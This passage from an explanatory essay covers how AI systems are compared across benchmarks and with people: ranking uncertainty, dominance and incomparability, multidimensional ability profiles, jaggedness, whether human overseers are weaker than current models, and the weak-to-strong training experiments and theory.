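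A lead in points is therefore weak evidence of dominance unless the spread is also known. *TraceDance* (2026) provides enough data to estimate the spread roughly, because it tests nine models on 107 benchmarks built from records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.8 leads the second-placed model by 4.2 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.7 to 6.6) and comes first in 99.9 percent of 5,000 resamplings of the benchmarks. If the benchmarks count about equally, that interval implies that the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of about 13 points across benchmarks, roughly three times the lead. If the gaps are also normally distributed, Opus 4.8 would beat the second-placed model on about 63 percent of the benchmarks and would have about a 1 percent chance of beating it on all of any given ten.

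Part of those 13 points is chance error within each benchmark, so the real ratio is higher. Even so, a model can be almost certain to rank first on average and still be very unlikely to win every benchmark. Adding benchmarks makes the average more precise, but it also gives the second-placed model more chances to win one.

Leading models also show reversals. On its Intelligence Index in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. But on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, it scored Fable 5.1 at 26.2 percent, below Sol at 28.2 and Astra at 33.2. The 2-point gap between Sol and Fable 5.1 could be chance, but Astra's 7-point lead over Fable 5.1, which ties with it overall, is harder to attribute to chance.

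The earlier Claude Fable 5 had a much larger lead on some tests when Anthropic released it. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that it scored 80.3 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6 for GPT 5.5. Anthropic claimed the best results on "nearly all" benchmarks, which implies that a rival matched or beat it on at least one.

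### Reversals that chance creates or hides

Chance errors can make a system that is better on every benchmark look better only on average. Suppose system A really leads system B by 3 points on each of ten benchmarks, every benchmark has 100 questions, and both systems score around 70 percent. If the errors are independent, each measured gap has a standard error of about 6.5 points. A will score higher than B on any one benchmark 68 percent of the time, but on all ten only 2 percent of the time. With 10,000 questions per benchmark, A would almost always win all ten.

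Chance can also hide a real reversal. If B's true score on one of the 100-question benchmarks is 2 points higher than A's, A will still score higher about 38 percent of the time.

Several recent methods measure this uncertainty. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the chance that each model would take each rank on a fresh draw of tasks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) tests every pair of models and uses the results to give each model a range of plausible ranks. Both methods show how certain an overall ranking is, but not whether the top model is best at everything.

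*Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment* (2024) draws its results as a partial order, with a line between two models only if the data are good enough to separate them. A diagram of incomparable systems would look the same, but here more data could fill in the missing lines.

Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, use people's votes between pairs of answers to compare models separately on coding, mathematics and following instructions. They discard a model only when there is enough statistical evidence that another is better on all three. On votes collected up to July 2025, three models remained, and none was ahead of either of the others on all three.

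*PerfArena* (2026) compares models by the efficiency of the code they write, including how much memory it uses. One model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one metric and significantly worse on none. Counting differences that are not significant as ties prevents chance from creating many false reversals, but it has two side effects.

Ties can hide small but real disadvantages. *PerfArena* concludes that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting of the metrics. That would be true if the scores were exact. But if the dominated model is slightly faster and the test was too small to detect the difference, a large enough weight on speed would rank it first.

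The other is that the relation may no longer be a partial order, because a model can be statistically tied with two others that aren't tied with each other. One of *PerfArena*'s two problem sets had 78 pairs of models, which implies 13 models. GPT-6 Astra dominated ten of the other twelve and was the only model that no other model dominated, so each of the remaining two must have been dominated by some model other than Astra. In a partial order, following the dominance relations upwards from either of those two would lead to Astra, so Astra would have dominated both of them as well.

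### Every task a computer could set

Adding tasks makes dominance rarer, and theorists have studied the extreme case, in which the battery contains every task a computer program could set. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the agent's next action from everything that has happened so far. Its *value* in an environment is its expected total reward there, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it, with environments in place of benchmarks.

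Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy meets this condition over all computable environments.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that policy Q dominates policy P. Q must do better than P somewhere, so there is a first point at which the two have seen the same history, choose different actions and go on to get different rewards. There is also an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on if the agent's next action is the one P would choose, and 0 forever if not. P does better than Q in this environment, so Q does not dominate P.

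Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", since each one rewards a particular policy and punishes its rivals. A program for a buddy environment needs to store only a finite history and a single action, so the environment is computable even if P is not. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments. No policy in these classes dominates any other, so a policy that repeats one action forever is incomparable with the best possible learner.

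Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already proposed a measure that ranks all policies across computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the value of policy π in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learner that records which actions have earned rewards.

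The Legg–Hutter measure is a weighted average, like an average of benchmark scores. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of such measures, one for every set of non-negative weights. Legg and Hutter's is the best known. Each measure puts all policies in a single order, apart from ties.

In the invented battery of coding, mathematics and translation, changing the weights moved system C in the ranking but could never put B above A, because A dominated B. Over all computable environments, no system dominates another, so an evaluator can rank either P or Q higher by putting almost all the weight on that system's buddy environment.

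Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter show that if the choice of machine is unrestricted, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as desired on some machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another.

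Leike and Hutter consider the machines in these proofs unnatural, and a good definition of a natural machine would weaken their result. They discuss requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but point out that somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

### Counting only the tasks that matter

A comparison could reasonably leave out buddy environments, since nobody needs a system that succeeds in one, and count dominance on the tasks people care about as enough. Shortening the list makes dominance more common, but leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the order depends on which tasks are chosen. In the invented battery, the three systems form the total order A, B, C if only coding and mathematics matter, and C, A, B if only translation matters, although their scores are the same in both cases.

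Benchmark designers routinely make this choice. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* compares three methods of training neural networks on eight problems. In one problem, an older type of network learns to predict the text of *War and Peace*. The plainest method beat two improved versions of it on that problem, which was unusual for this set. The paper suggests that a designer interested in modern networks might remove the problem, while a designer with other aims might keep it and remove others.

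The size of a lead can also depend on the list. Artificial Analysis's September result put GPT-6 Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that the two models performed similarly on what was apparently an earlier version of the Intelligence Index.

There can still be good reasons for choosing particular tasks. A company that needs code for mobile phones has good reason to care about energy use, and one system may really be better than another for that purpose. But the company has to choose its tasks before it sees the results. If system A wins seven of ten tasks and system B wins the other three, anyone who chooses afterwards can pick tasks that make either system better at everything on the list.

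Even a carefully chosen list of tasks may not rank the systems. If a purpose depends on ten tasks that correlate at 0.75, the first table shows that 60 percent of random pairs are incomparable. The people who chose the list must then decide how much performance on one task they would give up for better performance on another, or accept that neither system is stronger for their purpose.

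## Several abilities at once: comparing models with each other and with people

Evaluators who give each system separate scores for several abilities, instead of a single score, don't have to force incomparable systems into an order. They can also work out which test batteries would rank two systems clearly and which would not. Separate scores also let them compare people with models, for which a single score works especially badly.

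### From one ability to several

In multidimensional item response theory (MIRT), each system has an ability profile, which is a list of its values on several abilities. Each benchmark has a list of loadings, which set how much each ability counts towards the score. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

P = σ(a_b·θ_m − d_b)

Here θ_m is the model's profile, a_b is the benchmark's list of loadings, d_b is its difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped curve that the Epoch index also uses. The dot means multiplying each loading by the matching ability and adding the results, so with two abilities, a_b·θ_m is a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2. With one ability, the formula is ordinary one-dimensional IRT.

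Two invented models, A and B, have abilities (2, 0) and (1, 1.5). The first ability might be formal reasoning and the second command of language. Both benchmarks below have a difficulty of 1.

| Benchmark | Loadings | A's weighted ability | B's weighted ability | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | (1, 0.2) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 73% | 57% |
| Translation | (0.2, 1) | 0.4 | 1.7 | 35% | 67% |

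A wins on coding and B on translation, so the two models are incomparable on this battery.

### When one profile dominates another

As in the one-dimensional case, σ always rises and the difficulty cancels, so A's expected score on a benchmark is at least as high as B's exactly when

a_b·(θ_A − θ_B) ≥ 0.

A dominates B if A is at least as good as B on every benchmark in the battery and better on at least one.

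For the invented models, θ_A − θ_B is (1, −1.5), so the condition becomes a_b1 ≥ 1.5 a_b2. A does better on any benchmark that weights the first ability more than 1.5 times as heavily as the second. A dominates B if this is true of every benchmark in the battery, even though B is well ahead on the second ability, and B dominates A if every benchmark weights the first ability less than 1.5 times as heavily as the second. A model that leads on every ability dominates on any battery with positive loadings.

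Adding benchmarks doesn't always end dominance. Suppose the loadings in a battery run from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.6). A dominates B, and still would however many benchmarks evaluators added between those two. The loadings of an in-between benchmark are a positive mixture of the two extremes, so its value of a_b·(θ_A − θ_B) is the same mixture of two positive numbers. But a single benchmark with loadings (1, 0.8) would end the dominance.

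In this model, the share of random pairs that are incomparable depends on how varied the battery is. For two abilities that are independent and follow the same bell curve, we can calculate this share by drawing each list of loadings as an arrow on a graph and dividing the widest angle between arrows by 180 degrees. The arrows for coding and translation are about 67 degrees apart, so 37 percent of pairs are incomparable. For the narrower battery from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.6), the share is 11 percent.

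MIRT treats ten coding benchmarks with the same loadings as if they were one, so the formula leaves out the peculiarities of individual benchmarks. If A dominates B in a fitted MIRT model, it therefore means only that the abilities in the model give B no advantage on any benchmark in the battery.

### The axes are a choice

It is tempting to compare profiles one ability at a time and to conclude that A is better at reasoning and B at language. That conclusion depends on the axes, and the scores alone do not determine them. As Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, note, the data fix the parameters of MIRT only up to a linear transformation. Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning a recipe for mixing the abilities that can also be undone. An analyst can replace every profile θ with Mθ and every list of loadings a with (M⁻¹)ᵀa. Then

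(M⁻¹)ᵀa · Mθ = aᵀM⁻¹Mθ = a·θ

so every expected score stays the same. So does every value of a_b·(θ_A − θ_B), and with it the dominance relation.

For example, we can keep the first ability and replace the second with "twice the first plus the second". A's profile becomes (2, 4) and B's becomes (1, 3.5), so A now leads on both axes. The loadings for translation become (−1.8, 1), so the weighted abilities are still 0.4 for A and 1.7 for B, and B still wins on translation. A's lead on both axes no longer implies dominance, because one of the loadings is now negative.

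Analysts can rule out these particular axes by requiring positive loadings, though other choices usually remain. Changing the axes never affects which model wins on which benchmarks, but it may change which model appears to have more "reasoning ability."

### Strengths that can't make up for weaknesses

The MIRT formula is *compensatory*, meaning that enough of one ability makes up for a lack of another. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that only some tasks work this way. A person who tends to forget errands can compensate by planning carefully. But a person who has never learned the actions involved in driving can't compensate with excellent spatial reasoning.

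In a *non-compensatory* model, a task needs all its abilities at once. One version multiplies the chances of having enough of each:

P = σ(θ_1 − d_1) × σ(θ_2 − d_2)

The task now has a separate difficulty for each ability, and difficulty no longer cancels when we compare two models. If both difficulties are 0, A succeeds 44 percent of the time and B 60 percent. If the second difficulty falls to −3, so that almost any model has enough of the second ability, A succeeds 84 percent of the time and B 72 percent. Making one part of the task easier has therefore reversed the order of A and B. In the compensatory model with equal loadings, B would succeed more often than A at any difficulty.

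Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers both cases and everything between. For each ability k that a task needs, they subtract the demand from the system's ability to get a margin, m_k. They combine the K margins into

z = α − (1/τ) log((1/K) Σ e^(−τ m_k))

where α is a constant, and σ(z) is the chance of success. When τ is close to 0, the formula takes the average of the margins, and when τ is very large it takes the smallest. With α at 0 and margins of 3 and −1, z falls from 1 towards −1 as τ grows, and is about −0.3 when τ is 1. The same system may therefore look comfortably able to do the task or likely to fail, depending on how far its strengths can cover for its weaknesses.

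### How well profiles predict

A profile is useful if it predicts results that evaluators have not seen. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* tests this on 65 models and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Its version of MIRT has one general ability that affects performance on every question and three others whose influence varies. From a model's answers to 16 questions, chosen one at a time to be as informative as possible, it predicts the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points.

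This beats one-dimensional IRT, but when every model answered the same fixed set of well-chosen questions, one ability predicted about as well as several until the set reached 32 questions. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggests that the results also hold for them.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses many more abilities, estimating 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models. A language model labels each question with the abilities it requires, such as algebra or multi-step problem solving, and experts check samples of the labels. The paper measures how well its method predicts which questions a model gets right by AUC, which here is the chance that a question the model got right has a higher predicted score than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. On new questions from the same benchmark, the AUC ranges from 0.80 to 0.89. When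 predicting from one benchmark to another, the lowest AUC is 0.77, and the paper gives the highest as 0.86 in one place and 0.81 in another.

One-dimensional IRT scores exactly 0.5 in the same test because Zhang and colleagues give every new question the same default difficulty, so a model described by a single ability gets the same prediction for every question. The score is therefore weak evidence about how many abilities models have. The labels make it possible to predict better than guessing. The ability profiles are only partly stable across benchmarks. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks, and for 14 of those 19, the models' rankings correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks.

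Shang and colleagues try the harder task of predicting results in a different subject area. Their method estimates a question's demands from its text, and they test it on 11 groups of questions, such as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia. It works well within a group. When trained on one group and tested on another, it still has some success at ranking models on a given question, but its AUC for ranking questions for a given model falls close to 0.5. The figures also overstate typical performance because they are 90th percentiles, so about nine models in ten did no better.

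A strong general factor would produce this pattern, because models would rank similarly across subjects even if the details of their profiles didn't carry over. A supervisor usually knows already that a model is strong overall and wants to know which tasks it will get wrong. This evidence suggests that a model's profile in one subject is little help in predicting its errors in another.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fit a non-compensatory statistical model to results from 2,765 language models on 903 hard mathematics problems. It assumes that each language model either has or lacks each of 28 skills. The probability of solving a problem averages 0.53 for language models with every skill the problem needs and 0.15 for those that lack any of them. Even language models classified as having all the necessary skills therefore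 fail almost half the time, which shows that the 28 skills miss much of what makes these problems hard.

The profiles differ in shape. Qwen models are fairly even, with average mastery between about 0.55 and 0.75 on nearly all the skills, while DeepSeek models range from 0.58 on common divisors and multiples to 0.20 on vector operations. But a model's average mastery correlates at 0.96 with its plain accuracy, so the profiles add information about where models are weak and hardly change their ranking.

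### Scales defined in advance

The abilities in most of these studies depend on which models and questions the researchers happened to include. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead defined their scales before looking at any results, by writing rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unfamiliar a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings correlated 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

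A model's ability on one of these scales is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, on questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B has a natural science ability of 4.3, and it correctly answered 62 percent of the questions used to measure this. If evaluators repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, its average score would fall below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3. A model's ability also doesn't depend on other models' results, unlike its score on Epoch AI's index.

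Zhou and colleagues illustrate their scales with a system whose abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the system will fail because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. Its surplus on the third ability does not help. For the 15 language models they tested, a predictor based on the demand ratings was better at predicting success on new tasks and benchmarks than predictors based directly on the questions' text.

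They also found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning raises scores on logic, abstraction and, less predictably, understanding other minds. So a large model without that training and a small model with it could easily be incomparable.

Fixed scales could include people as well as models, since the rubrics describe tasks rather than whoever attempts them. Prunty and colleagues have started on this by rating 19,535 questions for the abilities that ordinary work requires. Hard questions tended to demand many abilities, which made the abilities difficult to separate, so the researchers merged 16 of them into eight. Among the six AI systems they profiled, the differences between abilities were larger than the differences between model families.

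The comparison does not yet include people. The researchers designed the demand levels so that most adults would meet level 1 and only a small minority would meet level 5. But they have not checked the levels against people's results, and they leave profiles of human workers to future research. Their questions contain no demands at level 5 and few at level 4, so the questions would do little to separate the best experts from the best models.

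### Four axes with people on them

In September 2026 a group of researchers published a version of the Epoch index that measures four abilities instead of one and includes people in the same table as the models. They added abilities because people and models find different things hard. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in some tests of abstract reasoning but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. Whether a single index ranked people above or below these models, its predictions would be wrong for one of the two kinds of test.

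The index treats nine tiers of people as test-takers. They range from the average person, through "skilled generalists" such as people with doctorates in other fields, to domain experts, top performers and committees of experts. Two tiers are for high-school students. The researchers use the compensatory formula with positive loadings, and raise the bottom of the curve to allow for guessing, so that expected scores on a four-option test start at 25 percent. They also tried a non-compensatory version, but the fitting procedure did not converge. A version between the two converged only under heavy constraints, and predicted worse.

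The data are very thin. Only 6 percent of the possible scores exist, which is about six for each test-taker, and many different combinations of abilities and loadings fit them equally well. With no further assumptions, repeated runs arrived at two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions about order:

- Some human tiers are at least as good as others on every ability. Domain experts rank at least as high as skilled generalists, for example, and a committee at least as high as its members. Where the order was unclear, as between top performers and committees of experts, they imposed none.
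- Each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last, and by more if the gap between releases is longer. The data can overrule this assumption, but not the one about people.

The axes still differed between runs with only the first assumption, but all ten runs produced the same four axes with both. The researchers thus assumed the dominance relations among the human tiers, and the index can't serve as evidence for them.

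To test the result, they estimated how well each version would predict held-out scores, summing the log probabilities it gave them. The final version's total was about 1,000 higher than the single-axis index's, with a standard error of 33. It was also 107 higher than the total for four axes with no ordering assumptions, and 191 higher than the total for three axes with both assumptions. Having several axes therefore improved the predictions much more than the assumptions about order did.

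This result favors several abilities much more clearly than Zhu's comparison of models alone, where three factors improved predictions only slightly. The two results are compatible because people and models differ in kind more than models differ from each other. The September table includes people and the puzzles that people find easy, and a single axis fits those scores worst.

The table below gives the results from six of the ten runs, using data up to the end of August 2026.

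| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles: ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average people, close to skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP chemistry and biology | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks: SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
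| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people, but with no data on current models |

The scientific result is the firmest. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6 percent, experts in the relevant field 81.2 percent, and people with or studying for doctorates in other fields 21.9 percent. The researchers caution that scores on these tests depend more on breadth of recall across a whole field than on the ability to do science. Every model on this axis since 2023, including some that nobody would have trusted to run a research project, ranks above the human tiers.

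The last row of the table gives almost no information about current models. Evaluators last ran the tests that define this axis on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90 percent. The positions of newer models on the axis come from the assumption that each release improves on the last. Running the old tests on current models would fill the gap with little effort.

The other four runs fit the scores equally well and use the same axes, but they put people in different places. On average, the human tiers are 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities, 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence, and almost unchanged on the scientific axis. In these runs, the best models are close to passing every human tier on agentic work but are still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

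Under the dominance condition, the best models and human experts are incomparable in both groups of runs, because the models lead on science and the experts lead on puzzles. The comparison with the average person is less certain. In six runs, the best models lead on all three axes that have current data, so they dominate the average person on any battery that uses only those axes. In the other four runs, the two are incomparable because of the puzzles.

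The researchers also extended recent trends in a straight line. In the six runs, models match the domain experts on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass the top performers by mid-2028. They pass committees of experts on agentic work by mid-2027. The 95 percent intervals around these dates extend several more years, and much longer for agentic work, partly because the human tiers there are based on a handful of measurements.

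### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers call a system *jagged* if it is very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this against a human baseline. For each task i, they calculate

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / s_i

where x_i is the model's score, μ_i is the human average and s_i is the human standard deviation. They cap z_i at 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the z_i across tasks.

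Their worked example uses a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, so J was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so J fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

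A jaggedness of zero means that the model is better than people by the same amount at everything, or worse by the same amount at everything. The model's overall level can still differ from people's, and its own scores can vary from one ability to another. People have uneven skills too, so a model whose strengths and weaknesses matched theirs would count as smooth.

We can't tell from J alone whether a model dominates the human average, but we sometimes can from J and the mean of the z_i together. With two tasks, the lower z_i is the mean minus J. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is 0.49 − 1.50, or about −1, so the model and the average are incomparable. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is 1.38 − 0.91, or about 0.5, so the model dominates the average on these two tasks, though it is still quite jagged. With N tasks, no z_i can be more than J√(N − 1) below the mean, so a mean above that value guarantees dominance.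 With ten tasks, however, this guarantee requires a mean more than three times J.

A model can also dominate the human average without dominating every person. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about a third of people would still beat Gemini 3 Pro at the visual puzzles. Anyone in that third who is not also among the top 1 or 2 percent of mathematics contestants is incomparable with the model on this small set of tests.

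Some unevenness is too fine for any short profile to capture. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of competence next to areas of error. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, and users have trouble predicting which will happen. A profile of four abilities, or even 35, would predict nearly the same score for both questions. According to *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), the systematic description of jaggedness is at an early stage.

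### Is a human overseer weaker than a current model?

Almost any overseer is weaker than the models on questions of scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, experts were still not weaker in August 2026. On long practical tasks, whether the overseer is weaker depends on which runs of the four-axis index one believes. For an expert overseer, "incomparable" fits the evidence better than "weaker", though this may change because models are improving on the axes where people still lead.

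A real overseer also has a worse profile than the human tiers suggest. The index's "domain expert" tier combines chemists' answers to chemistry questions with biologists' answers to biology questions. Outside their own subject, these people belong with the skilled generalists, who did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. So a chemist supervising a model that works across all the sciences is an expert on only a small part of what it does.

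Some of the human scores come from very few people. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the skilled generalist's 40 percent comes from one computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics. The expert's 90 percent comes from a university student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On the research-level benchmark FrontierMath, the committee's 35 percent is the share of problems that teams totalling about 40 people solved between them in four and a half hours. They might have scored considerably higher with more time, and an overseer may have much more time than they did or much less.

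The tests also leave out abilities that an overseer might rely on. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current benchmarks largely fail to measure metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), lifelong learning, and social and common-sense reasoning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties, which would fill some of the gaps. Better coverage might reveal human strengths that present tests miss, or show that models have already caught up.

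In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner gives reasons to expect the unevenness to last. Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check, as in mathematics and code, and less well for something like business strategy. Some jobs depend on context that is hard to put into text, such as which official guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Others involve physical work, or opponents who try to mislead the system. Toner claims only that the order in which AI gains abilities will matter, not that it will never do these things well. If so, combinations of people and AI may stay useful for a long time.

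Toner also describes the opposing view, that AI systems will soon do AI research and use it to fix whatever they are still bad at. Morris and colleagues likewise allow that jaggedness may be temporary. The change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro fits that view, though two tasks can't establish a trend.

Whichever view is right, an overseer needs to be good at checking the model's work, which draws on its own mix of abilities. If checking a chemical synthesis mainly takes knowledge of chemistry, most people are now worse at it than the model. But a person may still be better if it mainly takes knowing what the laboratory is trying to achieve and which shortcuts its staff would never accept. The benchmarks that define the four axes measure how well people and models do tasks, not how well they check them, so we can't use those benchmarks to determine which possibility is closer to the truth.

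## What "weak" and "strong" mean in weak-to-strong training

An overseer can supervise a system by checking what it does or by supplying the examples it learns from. In *weak-to-strong training*, a model thought to be less capable (the teacher) labels examples, and a model thought to be more capable (the student) learns from those labels. If students can end up better than their teachers, people may be able to train systems for tasks on which human judgement is unreliable.

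The term "weak-to-strong training" implies that someone has already ranked the teacher and student models. In the original experiment, researchers ranked them by size. Later theory doesn't require an overall ranking, and it suggests that a student gains most when its weaknesses differ from its teacher's.

### The experiment of 2023

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used small language models as stand-ins for people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model (trained it further on that task) using correct answers, and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers and used its score as a ceiling for the student's.

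They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles where the goal is to find the best move, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Students beat their teachers in nearly every case, but by very different amounts.

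| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% when the sizes were close | Recovers less | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | First training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations |

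The confidence method had the largest effect. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It worked mainly by making students copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes. With plain training, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they were more able to copy them.

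Training through intermediate models is a small-scale version of stepwise oversight, in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. This training clearly helped with chess, but in preliminary tests it helped only a little with language and not at all with reward modelling.

### Size as the ranking

All the models in the experiment belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared a general architecture and pretraining data. The computing power used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude. "Strong" meant larger, which is a reasonable shortcut within one family, where larger models usually do better at most things. Size is a less reliable measure of strength for models from different developers.

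Size did not always give the right order even here. Burns and colleagues mention datasets on which larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct answers. PGR is misleading in such cases. Suppose the small teacher scores 85 percent, the large model scores 80 when trained on correct answers, and the student scores 82. The PGR is (82 − 85) / (80 − 85), or 60 percent, which looks like a success although the student is worse than its teacher. PGR makes sense only for tasks on which the student could outperform the teacher, whatever their order on other tasks.

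The comparison with human supervisors is also imperfect. The students' pretraining data included a great deal of human writing, probably with questions much like those in the test, so the teachers' labels may only have had to draw out knowledge the students already had. A future system's most advanced abilities might instead come from reinforcement learning without human examples, and could be harder to draw out.

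### A guarantee based on disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a lower limit on how much a student gains. They treat each model as having a fixed *representation*, the set of features it computes from an input. Fine-tuning then fits a simple function, such as a weighted sum, to those features. The theorem has four assumptions:

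- Error is the average squared difference between a model's output and the correct value.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. Weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition.
- The student can express the target, meaning that one of the functions it can learn gives the correct value for every input.
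- The student finds the function closest to the teacher's labels over all inputs, as it could with unlimited examples.

Under these assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

where the disagreement, which the paper calls *misfit*, is the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

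The proof is geometric. Let g be the correct function, w the teacher's and s the student's, and let ‖a − b‖² stand for the average squared difference between two functions. Training makes s the point in the student's convex set that is closest to w, which mathematicians call the projection of w onto the set. Now move s a small fraction t of the way towards g. Convexity keeps it inside the set, and its squared distance from w changes by

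−2t⟨w − s, g − s⟩ + t²‖g − s‖²

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the average of a times b. If ⟨w − s, g − s⟩ were positive, a small enough t would bring s closer to w, which is impossible because s is already the closest point. So it is zero or negative, and

‖w − g‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² − 2⟨w − s, g − s⟩ ≥ ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − g‖².

In other words, the triangle formed by the three functions has an angle of at least 90 degrees at s, so the squared length of the side opposite s is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two sides. Subtracting the disagreement, ‖w − s‖², from both sides gives the theorem.

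*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of error measures called Bregman divergences, which includes, up to a constant, cross-entropy, the usual measure for training classifiers. Ordinary classifiers don't form a convex set, so the student has to learn a weighted average of k of them, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Training also has to measure the gap between student and teacher in the reverse of the usual direction. The guarantee covers only the loss, so the student may not answer more questions correctly than the teacher.

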